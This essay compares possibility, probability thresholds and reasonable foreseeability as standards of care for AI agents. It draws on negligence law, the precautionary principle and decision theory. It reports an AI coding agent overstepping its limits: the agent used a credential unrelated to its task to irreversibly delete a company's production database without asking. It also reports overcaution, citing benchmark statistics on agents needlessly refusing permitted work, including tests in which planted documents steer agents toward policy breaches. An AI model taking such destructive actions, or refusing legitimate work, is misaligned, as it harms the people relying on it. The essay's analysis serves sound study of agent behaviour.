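# Possibility, Probability and Reasonable Foreseeability as Standards of Care for AI Agents

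## What is a standard of care, and what are the three candidates for AI agents?

A standard of care is the level of caution an actor must show to avoid being at fault. The term comes from the law of negligence, under which people who injure others through carelessness have to compensate them. Drivers, surgeons and landlords all owe the people around them some caution, but not perfect caution. A driver must watch for other cars, for example, but doesn't have to stop at every green light in case somebody runs the red.

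The same question now comes up for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step supervision. Earlier chatbots mostly produced text, and a person then chose what to do with it. Agents "can act, with direct effects on their environment", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Every agent has a developer, who builds it, a deployer, who puts it into service, and a user, who gives it the task. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

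An agent makes many small choices about caution, such as whether to confirm an address before sending a file. A human employee makes most of these choices by habit and common sense, and nobody writes them down. Somebody has to train or instruct an agent to make them well, and that requires some idea of which harms are worth guarding against.

Understanding the candidate rules requires two more terms, hazard and risk. A hazard is a way in which an action could cause harm. For example, a deletion command might wipe the wrong files, or an email might disclose a secret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard a little more broadly, as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and distinguishes it from risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Calling something a hazard doesn't specify how probable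 or severe the harm is, so it leaves open whether anyone ought to do anything about it.

A precaution is anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as checking, asking first, making a backup or declining the task. Precautions take time and money and sometimes try the user's patience, and declining gives up the whole benefit of the task. Without these drawbacks, an agent could take every precaution and nobody would need a standard of care. Because of them, an agent can also err through over-caution, which means refusing, stopping or asking when the risk does not warrant it.

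### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to remove the backups too. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS fell back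 on a copy three months old. Railway's account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It adds that a deletion through Railway's website could have been reversed for 48 hours, while the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. It also recovered the data, which Crane announced that Sunday, as Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

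The agent could easily have checked which environments used the volume, read Railway's documentation, or asked Crane. When Crane later demanded an explanation, the agent listed these omissions and the safety rules it had broken. Much of the press coverage focused on this "confession". It is weak evidence about causes, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action will write something plausible whether or not it matches the process that produced the action. The sequence of events is better evidence. The agent ran an irreversible command based on a guess, without asking anyone first.

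### Three rules

An agent is considering an action *a*, and P(h | a) is the probability that a harm *h* happens if it takes that action. Each candidate rule gives a condition under which the agent must guard against *h*.

Under possibilistic caution, the agent must guard against *h* if *h* is possible at all. For practical purposes, the condition is P(h | a) > 0, so a harm with one chance in ten billion gets the same treatment as a harm with even odds. The rule is appealing because it requires no estimates and doesn't let an agent justify skipping a precaution by calling the danger remote. However, "possible" could mean that the laws of physics allow the harm, or only that the agent's information does not rule it out. The second meaning is usually the relevant one for an agent at work. For example, an agent that has not looked inside a storage volume cannot rule out that the volume holds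 something valuable.

A probability threshold replaces "possible" with a number. The agent must guard against *h* if P(h | a) ≥ t, where *t* is fixed in advance at, say, 1% or one in a million. Below *t*, the agent may ignore the hazard. As *t* approaches zero, the rule approaches possibilistic caution. A single threshold doesn't account for severity, so if *t* is 1%, the agent may ignore a 0.9% chance of a death just as it may ignore a 0.9% chance of a spelling mistake. This makes it narrower than the "risk threshold" that Bengio and colleagues define, which is a limit between acceptable and unacceptable risks and need not be a number. Because risk in their sense includes severity, a risk threshold can allow a higher probability of typos than of deaths. A probability threshold can do so only if somebody sets a different *t* for each kind of harm.

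Reasonable foreseeability sets the standard by what a hypothetical reasonable actor would do, rather than by a number. Let R be the reasonable actor, *i* the information available to the agent, and *c* a precaution. The agent must take *c* before doing *a* if R, in the agent's position and knowing *i*, would foresee that *a* might cause *h* and would take *c* first. The agent does not have to guard against far-fetched risks, which a person can imagine but a reasonable actor would dismiss.

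This rule comes from negligence law, and its best-known modern American wording is in the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Section 3 defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care and lists the main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, emphasizes the word "foreseeable" in the first two. Negligence depends on how the danger would have looked beforehand to a reasonable person, rather than on any correct figure for the probability of harm that may be available in hindsight.

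The test is objective, so someone who never thought of the danger is still at fault if a reasonable person would have thought of it. As Zipursky reads the Restatement's comments, an actor may not always rely on what it already knows, because reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how likely an injury is. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a document that the defendant drafted does not determine what a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen. If that is right, a developer could not make a hazard unforeseeable by leaving it off the agent's list of things to watch for.

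The words "in its position" are difficult to interpret for an agent. An agent can read a cloud provider's entire documentation in the time a person takes to find the page, which suggests that it should foresee more than a person would. But it may also lack knowledge that every employee has. Abdelwahab remarks that a human knows that production and staging are different even when the software treats them alike, and that an agent often does not. The wording of the rule does not settle whether the reasonable actor should lack the same knowledge as the agent or know what a competent engineer would know, and the strictness of the rule depends heavily on which reading is chosen.

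Reasonable foreseeability also can't be reduced to a probability threshold, because no single value of *t* fits how a sensible person behaves. Such a person will send a colleague a rough draft that very probably contains a typo, but will read an account number twice before wiring the firm's savings, even though mistakes there are rare.

### Which hazards count, and how much to do about them

The phrase "guard against" still needs explaining. It leaves open which hazards an agent has to take into account and how much the agent has to do about them.

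Possibilistic caution and the probability threshold, as they stand, determine only which hazards count. Suppose an agent is about to delete a volume, and the loss of live data counts as a hazard under whichever rule applies. The agent could guard against the loss by reading the volume's label, inspecting its contents, copying them to another provider, or refusing to delete anything, and neither rule specifies which. How strict the rules are depends on how much precaution they require. If guarding against a harm means eliminating every chance of it, possibilistic caution stops nearly all work. If any precaution is enough, however slight, the same rule is easy to satisfy and may achieve very little.

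Reasonable foreseeability addresses both questions, since the reasonable actor has to foresee the harm and also think the precaution worth taking. Of the factors the Restatement lists, likelihood and severity help determine how serious the danger is, and the burden of precautions helps determine how much is worth doing about it. The probability threshold and the possibility rule therefore each need a further rule about how much precaution is enough before they can be compared fairly with the full negligence test.

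In negligence law, courts have also used foreseeability to decide whether the defendant owed the injured person any care (duty) and whether the injury is closely enough connected to the fault (proximate cause). Zipursky describes the meaning of foreseeability as "accordion-like". The version that can guide an agent during a task is the one used to decide breach, the stage at which a court considers whether care was lacking.

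### What the agent should do, and who answers for it

A standard of conduct for an AI agent describes when the software should check something, when it should ask, and when it should proceed with the task. Developers need such a standard to train and test an agent. Liability concerns which people or companies, if any, must pay when an agent has caused harm. Writers on AI and law often shift between the two without saying so, partly because both are described in terms of reasonable care.

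*Acting with AI* (2026), for example, presents its "Reasonable Agent Standard" as a standard of care for developers, although the name sounds like a rule for agents. A system meets the standard if its interface and architecture enforce certain norms of joint planning, for instance through gates where a person must confirm an action and logs that allow someone to reconstruct what happened. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses a clearer name, the "reasonable AI developer" standard, for its test of a developer's safety architecture and design choices. An agent could pass through every confirmation gate that such a standard requires and still do something foolish between two of them.

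The PocketOS case shows how different the answers to the two questions can be. The agent clearly should have checked, or asked, before an irreversible deletion, but fault among the humans is disputed. Crane blames Cursor for guardrails that failed, and Railway for an interface that deleted a production volume without any confirmation. He also writes that he had no warning that a token created for managing web domains could delete volumes, and that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, but concedes that the set-up process did not make it obvious which to choose. Whether PocketOS was careless with its token may well depend on who is right about this, but the agent should have checked either way. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the case, notes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded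 the access it had.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that the foreseeability requirement makes it hard to hold users liable in negligence for what an agent does, though less so as the typical failures of agents become common knowledge. A harm can also be foreseeable to the developer but not to the agent. An agent working on a single task may have no way to notice a mistake that happens once in 100,000 tasks, but a developer whose agents perform ten million tasks should expect about a hundred such mistakes. The developer can therefore be at fault even though the agent did nothing that a reasonable actor in its place would have avoided.

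### An invented example: forty storage volumes

The three rules lead to nearly the same result for the PocketOS deletion, so it does little to help choose among them. The harm was possible, any sensible engineer would have foreseen it, and because the target was unverified, its probability would have exceeded most thresholds anyone would propose. The following invented case is more revealing because it combines a small probability of harm, a serious loss and precautions that impose some burden.

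A company asks an agent to delete 40 cloud storage volumes labeled "unused". Each volume has a 0.5% chance of holding live data, and losing that data would cost the company $20,000. For each volume, the agent can delete it immediately, or first run a check, which costs $1 and cuts the chance of destroying live data to 0.02%. It can also ask the volume's owner, which costs $15, mostly in the owner's time, and removes the risk.

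| Course of action | Cost per volume | Cost for all 40 | Remaining chance of loss, per volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete straight away | $0 | $0 | 0.5% |
| Check, then delete | $1 | $40 | 0.02% |
| Ask the owner, then delete | $15 | $600 | 0% |

We assume that nobody can undo a deletion, that the $20,000 covers all the damage from one lost volume, and that the agent knows all of these figures. The last assumption is generous, because a real agent will usually have to estimate such numbers or do without them. The agent at PocketOS, for example, had no figure for the chance that its target was a production volume.

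## Why not make an agent guard against every harm that could happen?

An agent with no estimate of the chance of harm, like the one at PocketOS, cannot apply a probability threshold, but it can still apply possibilistic caution. With a moment's thought, the PocketOS agent would have realized that the volume might hold production data, and under possibilistic caution that possibility alone was a reason not to delete it.

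### The case for leaving probabilities out

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, and Knightian uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but have no basis for the probabilities. Sunstein imagines an urn of 250 balls, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000, drawing a green one loses $1,000, and nobody will disclose the mix. He considers it arbitrary to treat the two colors as equally likely, since nothing supports equal odds over any other odds. He concedes that such pure uncertainty is rare. More often people can at least put bounds on a probability, such as above 1% and below 5%.

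Even when an agent can estimate the probability of a harm, the estimate may be wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) makes this point about human experts. They have made mistakes before, so anyone who doesn't fully trust their exact probabilities is really deciding under uncertainty. The problem is worst for very small probabilities. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a harm at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is wrong, in which case the true chance is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the agent's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

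The case for guarding against every possible harm is stronger when the harm can't be undone. If an agent misjudges a risk and moves a file to the wrong folder, somebody can notice and move it back, so the bad estimate does little damage. Noticing the mistake doesn't help if the agent has permanently deleted the file.

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005), a paper on nanotechnology, describes a case in which possibility alone seems enough to decide what someone should do. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should obviously heed the warning. Hansson calls this a mere possibility argument because it draws a conclusion about what to do solely from the fact that an action can lead to some result.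 He contrasts it with the argument that research on tiny drug-carrying devices should stop because they might prove toxic years later. That argument is much weaker, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, whereas the visitor gives up nothing of value by putting the pistol down.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

The simplest form of possibilistic caution ignores both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Maximin, a rule from decision theory, considers severity but still ignores likelihood. It selects the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If u(a, s) is the value of the result when the agent does *a* and the world is in state *s*, maximin selects the action with the largest minimum of u(a, s) over all states. Because maximin ranks the options against each other, it always permits at least one, even when every option could end badly.

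The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the maximin rule in a 2006 essay, which Sunstein discusses at length. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose B. That seems right if nobody knows the odds, but Sunstein points out that A might be better if it had a 99.99999% chance of paying $100 and B had the same chance of ending in a slap.

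Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under certain conditions, three of which he takes from John Rawls's work on justice. The person choosing must have no reliable probabilities, care very little about gaining more than maximin guarantees, and face possible outcomes from the other options that they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic. The PocketOS deletion fits these conditions well. The agent had no reliable probability to use, saving a few minutes was worth almost nothing, and the loss of the company's live database was grave and realistic.

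Sunstein considers four objections to this argument for maximin. He ranks as weakest the objection that the conditions make the advice close to trivial, since people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe when they give up almost nothing to do so. In disputes over climate or new technology, precautions are usually expensive. When probabilities are missing, he proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much following maximin would sacrifice to avoid it. For example, under maximin an option with outcomes of 10 and −5 beats one with outcomes of 15 and −6, even if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters. Earlier, in *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), he judged the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive in a few special conditions. Triviality is a less serious objection for AI agents than for regulators, because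 many of an agent's precautions take little effort and an agent may still omit them.

Gardiner's version faces other objections. *There is no core to precaution* argues from practices in navigation that no single decision rule captures what being careful means. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that worst-case reasoning is better justified by aversion to risk than by aversion to unknown probabilities, and describes versions that give worst cases more attention while still considering other outcomes.

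### Degrees of possibility

Possibility theory grades possibility on a scale instead of treating it as a yes-or-no judgment. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, proposed it in 1978, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it further. Each state of the world s has a degree of possibility π(s), from 0 for impossible to 1 for entirely possible, and at least one state has degree 1. The possibility of an event A, written Π(A), is the highest π(s) among the states in A.

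Zadeh's example is the number of eggs a man called Hans eats for breakfast. Hans could easily eat three, so three eggs have possibility 1. But he usually eats two, so the probability of three is only 0.1. High possibility therefore doesn't imply high probability, although an impossible event can't be probable.

Dubois and Prade also proposed a cautious way to choose between actions. An action's score is the minimum, over all states, of max(1 − π(s), u(s)), where u(s) runs from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. If every state is entirely possible, the score is the same as maximin's. The less possible a bad state is, the less it lowers the score. If an agent assigns a possibility of 0.3 to a volume holding live data, and losing the data has value 0, deleting the volume scores 0.7. If a check lowers the possibility to 0.1, the score rises to 0.9. The check would not change the result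 under bare possibility or maximin.

To get this advantage, somebody has to put possibility and value on a common scale, and the degrees of possibility may be as hard to justify as the probabilities they replace. If the agent may ignore everything below 0.2, for example, the rule has become a threshold on a different scale. Small possibilities also don't add up, so the possibility that at least one of forty volumes holds live data is only the highest of the forty degrees. With probabilities, forty independent chances of 0.5% combine to about 18%, and an agent about to delete forty volumes ought to know that.

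### Strong and weak precaution

The precautionary principle is the closest counterpart in public policy to possibilistic caution, and it comes in weak and strong forms. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) collects many of them. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, issued at a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. A European conference on the seas went further still, declaring that even a small doubt about safety is sufficient to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

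For an agent, the weak form means that it can't skip an easy check just because nobody has proved that the volume is live. Sunstein doesn't object to this. The strong form means that the agent must leave the volume alone until somebody has proved that it is not live. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* quotes a formulation by the risk researcher Terje Aven that falls between the two. Under it, if an activity's consequences could be serious and are scientifically uncertain, either precautions should be taken or the activity should not go ahead.

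### Every action might end in disaster

Bare possibility becomes hard to apply as a standard once an agent considers more than one hazard. Hansson observes that people can produce an unlimited number of mere possibility arguments, because almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war. An agent's routine work could also lead to harm. Renaming a file might break a forgotten script at a hospital, and a meeting invitation might bring together two people who go on to commit a crime.

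Statisticians commonly advise against assigning a probability of zero to anything short of a contradiction, since no later evidence could then change the estimate. A careful agent that estimates probabilities will follow that advice, so for any action *a*, it will give some terrible harm *h* a probability P(h | a) above zero. If guarding against a harm means removing every chance of it, the agent isn't allowed to take any action.

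Requiring only a slight precaution against each possible harm doesn't help much. The list of possible harms has no end, so an agent that spent a second on each would never begin its task. Precautions are also actions, with possible harms of their own. For instance, asking a volume's owner a question might reveal a confidential project to the wrong person.

### Inaction might end in disaster too

An agent could not meet this standard even by doing nothing. Sunstein argues in a 2003 article that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because inaction also creates risks, and a principle that forbids every possible risk must forbid inaction too.

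Most of his evidence comes from regulation. Requiring long testing of new medicines protects some patients from untested drugs but deprives others of drugs that would have helped them. Rejecting nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A strict limit on arsenic could make local water systems so expensive that people switch to private wells with more arsenic. The Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout of Chernobyl, and it isn't clear that the benefit to their health outweighed the anxiety, depression and suicides that such a move can cause.

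Sunstein's objection is that the strong principle's requirements contradict each other, which differs from the more familiar complaint that precaution costs too much. A critic who says that the principle would impoverish a country has only described another harm that it would require precautions against.

He also explains that people rarely notice the contradiction because they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, tend to think of nature as benign, and concentrate on the dangers that come easily to mind. People may well judge an agent's work in a similar way. A reviewer who reads the log can see the damage from a bad command but not the damage that a withheld command would have prevented. If an agent declines to restart a failed payment server because a restart might corrupt the data, the shop's lost sales are recorded somewhere else, if at all.

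### When doing harm is worse than allowing it

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, reach near-total inaction from a different starting point. They argue that a common moral view leads to it, and they present this as a sign that something in the view has to change, not as a recommendation.

The argument begins with the side effects of ordinary acts such as driving to the supermarket, which slightly delays other drivers. If some of them conceive a child that day, a difference of milliseconds can determine which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. That child will grow up to drive and have children too. According to figures cited by MacAskill and Mogensen, the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal. Over the generations, the trip to the supermarket will therefore cause some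 deaths and prevent others, and nobody can predict which.

The next premise is that the driver has no more reason to expect harms than benefits among these distant effects, and no more reason to expect harm from driving than from staying at home. The argument then relies mainly on two moral principles. One, the doctrine of doing and allowing, is that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. The other, the harm-benefit asymmetry, is that the reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons to provide an equal benefit. The argument also depends on the assumptions that a person who doesn't know the outcomes should average them, weighted by probability, and that the distant effects matter far more than the immediate ones.

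A simplified calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose there are N distant outcomes at stake, and each has probability *p* of bringing a benefit and the same probability of bringing an equal harm, whatever the person does. A benefit counts as +1, a harm the person allows as −1, and a harm the person causes as −k, where k is greater than 1. The expected value of staying at home is then Np(1 − 1), which is zero. The expected value of driving is Np(1 − k), which is negative and becomes more negative as N grows. Unless the groceries are worth more than Np(k − 1), the driver should stay at home and, ideally, move as little as possible.

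MacAskill and Mogensen offer the Dice of Fortuna as an analogy. If you shake a box of enchanted dice, you earn $1, and the roll will either save a life or kill someone, depending on whether it is below the average. On standard non-consequentialist views, which limit doing harm even for the sake of a greater good, you shouldn't shake the box.

Several replies try to show that the driver doesn't do the distant harms. One is that other people's free choices come in between. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that someone who sells weapons to a murderous dictator does harm through the dictator's choices. A long and obscure causal chain doesn't excuse the driver either. If pressing a button on a mysterious machine will leave a member of the audience dead, whoever presses it has killed that person, even if the machine has many millions of parts. Another reply is that an act harms people only if it leaves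 them worse off, and people who owe their existence to the act would not otherwise have existed. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owes their existence to the act.

Another reply, based on fairness, is that nobody can expect before the trip to be worse off because of it, so perhaps everyone could accept it. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with Frances Kamm's case of an ambulance whose onboard AI prevents it from stopping for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to a greater number of deaths among the patients. They think it would be wrong for the town to use this ambulance, even though everyone there might be safer in expectation. They are less sure about the objection that staying still can itself be a way of doing harm, as when an earthquake throws one person onto another and the first stays there, suffocating the second. They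 answer that such cases are unusual.

The philosopher James Lenman had already argued that people may ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious agent could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that "foreseeable" can't mean "above some fixed probability" here, because a chance small enough to ignore for one death might be too large to ignore for a million. If what counts as foreseeable also depends on how severe the harm is, they see nothing in Lenman's standard that would block their argument.

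*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, reports a suggestion by David O'Brien that only intended harms should fall under the special prohibition, as in the traditional doctrine of double effect. This would excuse the shopper, who doesn't intend any road deaths. But the prohibition would then no longer explain why a driver may not run over one person on the way to rescuing five, since that death isn't intended either. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, suggests that the benefits may so far outnumber the harms that causing both is permissible, even if each harm weighs much more than a benefit. In the calculation above, however, extra benefits wouldn't change which option scores higher, because they would be just as likely if the driver stayed at home. The post also compares the shopper to a motorist who unknowingly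 delays a bank robber by a few minutes, which doesn't harm the robbery's victims. This comparison is less convincing, because the same bank is robbed either way, while the trip for milk may kill somebody who would otherwise have lived.

MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, so that the distant effects of one's actions favor acting. They admit that this is extremely demanding. The forum post argues that it doesn't solve the problem, because anything that makes a long future more likely also makes a future with vast suffering more likely.

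The argument's comparison between driving and staying at home matters most for possibilistic caution, because staying at home doesn't make anybody's death less likely. It only changes whether the person causes the harm or allows it, so it isn't a precaution. The argument therefore applies to an agent only if the agent's rule gives extra weight to harms it causes itself. A developer might easily write such a rule, since "do no harm" sounds safer than "prevent harm". If the calculation included enough unpredictable side effects, the rule would push the agent toward doing nothing, even if every probability were correct.

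### Can the rule be rescued?

Defenders of precaution, such as Sandin, Peterson and colleagues in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, deny that it has to be absolute. One common way to limit the rule is to apply it only to catastrophes. The rule then still depends only on possibility, because a catastrophe counts however unlikely it is, so the limit doesn't prevent paralysis. Hansson's example of a chain of events ending in war already involves a catastrophe. The limit also leaves an agent without guidance for most of its work, where the likely harms are lost files and misdirected payments.

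A more popular repair is to require some minimum of evidence. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars who disagree about nearly everything else in this debate seem to agree that precaution is warranted only against a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched one. Sunstein's strong principle also includes a low threshold of scientific plausibility. This resolves the hospital script and criminal meeting cases, but the rule no longer depends on possibility alone. Sunstein remarks that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must already be able to say something about its probability. If "realistic" means "probable enough", the rule has become a probability threshold. If it means that an informed person would take the danger seriously, the rule is close to reasonable foreseeability. Requiring a minimum of evidence also doesn't answer Sunstein's point about inaction, because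 the dangers of withholding a medicine or burning coal are realistic.

Hansson proposes two tests for comparing the possibilities on both sides. The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could also have an opposite result that is at least as plausible and important. For example, insect-sized flying robots might be used for attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that prevents a war. The test of alternative causes is whether the same bad result, or one equally bad, could happen without the action. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but any other useful technology might too, so this is no special reason to oppose nanotechnology.

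These tests suit an agent quite well. Without needing any numbers, it can dismiss the possibility that deleting a volume will somehow lead to war, since keeping the volume might lead to war just as easily, and still consider the possibility of destroying live data, which is specific to deletion. But the agent no longer guards against every harm that could happen, and Hansson doesn't intend the tests to override probabilities where people have them. His later procedure, in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), adds a scientific evaluation of the arguments and an assessment of how serious they are, which considers whether the effects are novel, unlimited in space or time, or liable to disturb complex systems. This is sensible advice about possibilities, but it goes well beyond possibilistic caution.

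### The forty storage volumes

In the invented example, bare possibilistic caution forbids the agent to delete any of the forty volumes immediately, because each has a 0.5% chance of holding live data. It also forbids deletion after the $1 check, because a 0.02% chance remains. The agent therefore has to ask every owner, which costs $600 in total, compared with $40 for checking. Over 5,000 such volumes, asking would cost $70,000 more than checking and would prevent, on average, one loss of $20,000. The agent would still have to ask even if a better check cut the risk to one in a billion.

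The agent can delete anything only because the example assumes that asking the owner removes all risk. Real owners forget what they have stored, and if there is any chance that an owner is mistaken, the rule forbids deletion even after asking. Keeping the volumes is no safer by this standard, since an intruder might steal old customer records from them.

Maximin also leads the agent to ask the owners, which costs $15 at worst, while the other two options could cost the company $20,000 or more. But maximin works poorly if the agent can't reach the owners and has to delete the volumes. The worst case is then a loss of $20,000 without the check and $20,001 with it, so an agent following maximin would skip the check to save $1, even though the check makes the $20,000 loss 25 times less likely.

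This use of maximin doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, because the agent knows the probabilities. If the agent didn't know them, and the company could hardly survive losing a volume, the conditions would support spending the $15.

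## What does over-caution cost in practice?

In theory, an agent that had to guard against every possible harm could do almost nothing. Roboticists encountered this problem in practice well before language models could run commands or spend money.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot that has to cross a crowded room may stand still instead. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem and traced it to navigation software that rates every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complicated enough. A usable path normally exists, since people walk through the same crowds every day.

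The robot's software predicts where pedestrians will go by estimating each person's position and velocity and projecting them forward, so an error in velocity matters more as time passes. If the velocity estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 meters per second, the predicted position is uncertain by about 0.3 meters after one second and 1.5 meters after five. After five seconds, a zone of two standard deviations on either side is 6 meters wide, and wider if the software allows for people speeding up or turning. With several pedestrians, the zones overlap and cover the room. The software chooses the path with the lowest combined penalty for length and collision risk. Once every path runs through somebody's zone, it stops the robot or sends it on a long detour.

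If a robot's predictions of where pedestrians will be follow a normal distribution, every spot on the floor has a nonzero probability of being occupied. A robot that avoided every spot where a collision was possible would therefore freeze as soon as one pedestrian entered the room. Software that weighs probabilities can handle a sparse crowd, but not a dense one.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect prediction of people's movements would not solve this problem. Each pedestrian's future path takes up part of a fixed floor area, so as the crowd grows, the free space shrinks and the best remaining route gets worse. Three friends walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor, even though they would make room for the robot. The software does not account for this because it treats their paths as unaffected by what the robot does.

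Trautman's solution is to predict the robot and the people jointly. Let fᴿ be the robot's path, f¹ to fⁿ the paths of the n pedestrians, and z the observations so far. The joint prediction is

p(fᴿ, f¹, …, fⁿ | z) = (1/Z) × ψ × p(fᴿ | z) × p(f¹ | z) × … × p(fⁿ | z)

Each p on the right is a prediction for one individual alone, and Z scales the total probability to one. The new term, ψ, makes a combination of paths less probable if it brings two individuals close together at the same moment. For each pair at each moment, ψ includes a factor of 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between them, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. Trautman chose α between 0.9 and 0.99, so the factor is close to 1 for people far apart and between 0.01 and 0.1 for people in the same spot. In the most probable combinations, therefore, everybody bends their path a little, and the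 robot follows its own path in one of these combinations. If somebody doesn't make room, the new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman tested this in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, where the robot had to travel 6 meters through the crowd. A run counted as unsafe if he had to stop the robot because a collision looked imminent. This happened in 63.5% of 126 runs with software that ignored cooperation, and in 19.4% of 108 runs with software that predicted individuals in much the same way but also modeled cooperation. A simpler cooperative version, with cruder predictions of where each person was heading, was unsafe in 28.1% of 89 runs, which suggests that modeling cooperation mattered more than predicting individuals well. Trautman was judging his own design, so the exact size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. Neither version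 was reliable in the densest crowds.

The more evasive robot was also more dangerous, because it tried to avoid people by creeping along the walls and couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely.

### Agents that refuse ordinary work

Language models can also be over-cautious because a harmless request superficially resembles a harmful one, which is how *XSTest*, an early test by Röttger and colleagues, explained needless refusals, as recounted in *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026). For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". *OR-Bench*, by Cui and colleagues, established the effect with 80,000 prompts and 32 models. In those tests, a needless refusal left the user without an answer. When an agent refuses, it can also leave a job half-finished.

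*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in areas such as finance, software operations and office work. The conversations averaged 14.7 turns, and in many of them a simulated user or a planted document tried to lead the agent into breaking a policy. The study recorded how often each agent completed something the policy prohibited, and how often it needlessly refused or restricted something the policy allowed. The table gives five of the results.

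| Model | Unsafe completions | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused permitted work more than twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol without being any safer. Mistral Large 3 blocked a third of legitimate work and still let through more than half of the prohibited actions, so its many refusals were poor evidence of safety.

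Refusals can also lead to more refusals. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by putting examples of refusals into an agent's history and then giving it ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the tasks at first, but 14.8% after 20 such examples. Qwen3-30B stayed below 1% throughout, so not every model shows the effect. Where it does occur, an agent that correctly turns down several bad requests may become less useful for the rest of the session.

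Current agents, however, fail more often by acting when they should stop than by being over-cautious. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was fine to carry out and the other contained a reason to refuse or ask for clarification. On average, the agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Some failures on the tasks they should have carried out were ordinary mistakes in using tools, so the rate of needless stopping was below 19.4%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at stopping than at acting, with 79.0% against 76.5%.

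### Questions that miss the point

An agent that asks a question instead of refusing loses less of the task's benefit, but it still uses somebody's time. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with several pieces of information removed, blurred or contradicted. An agent can recover this information only by asking a simulated colleague. The benchmark scores the questions by precision P, the share that address a real gap, and recall R, the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, with a precision of 8%, scores only 14.5%.

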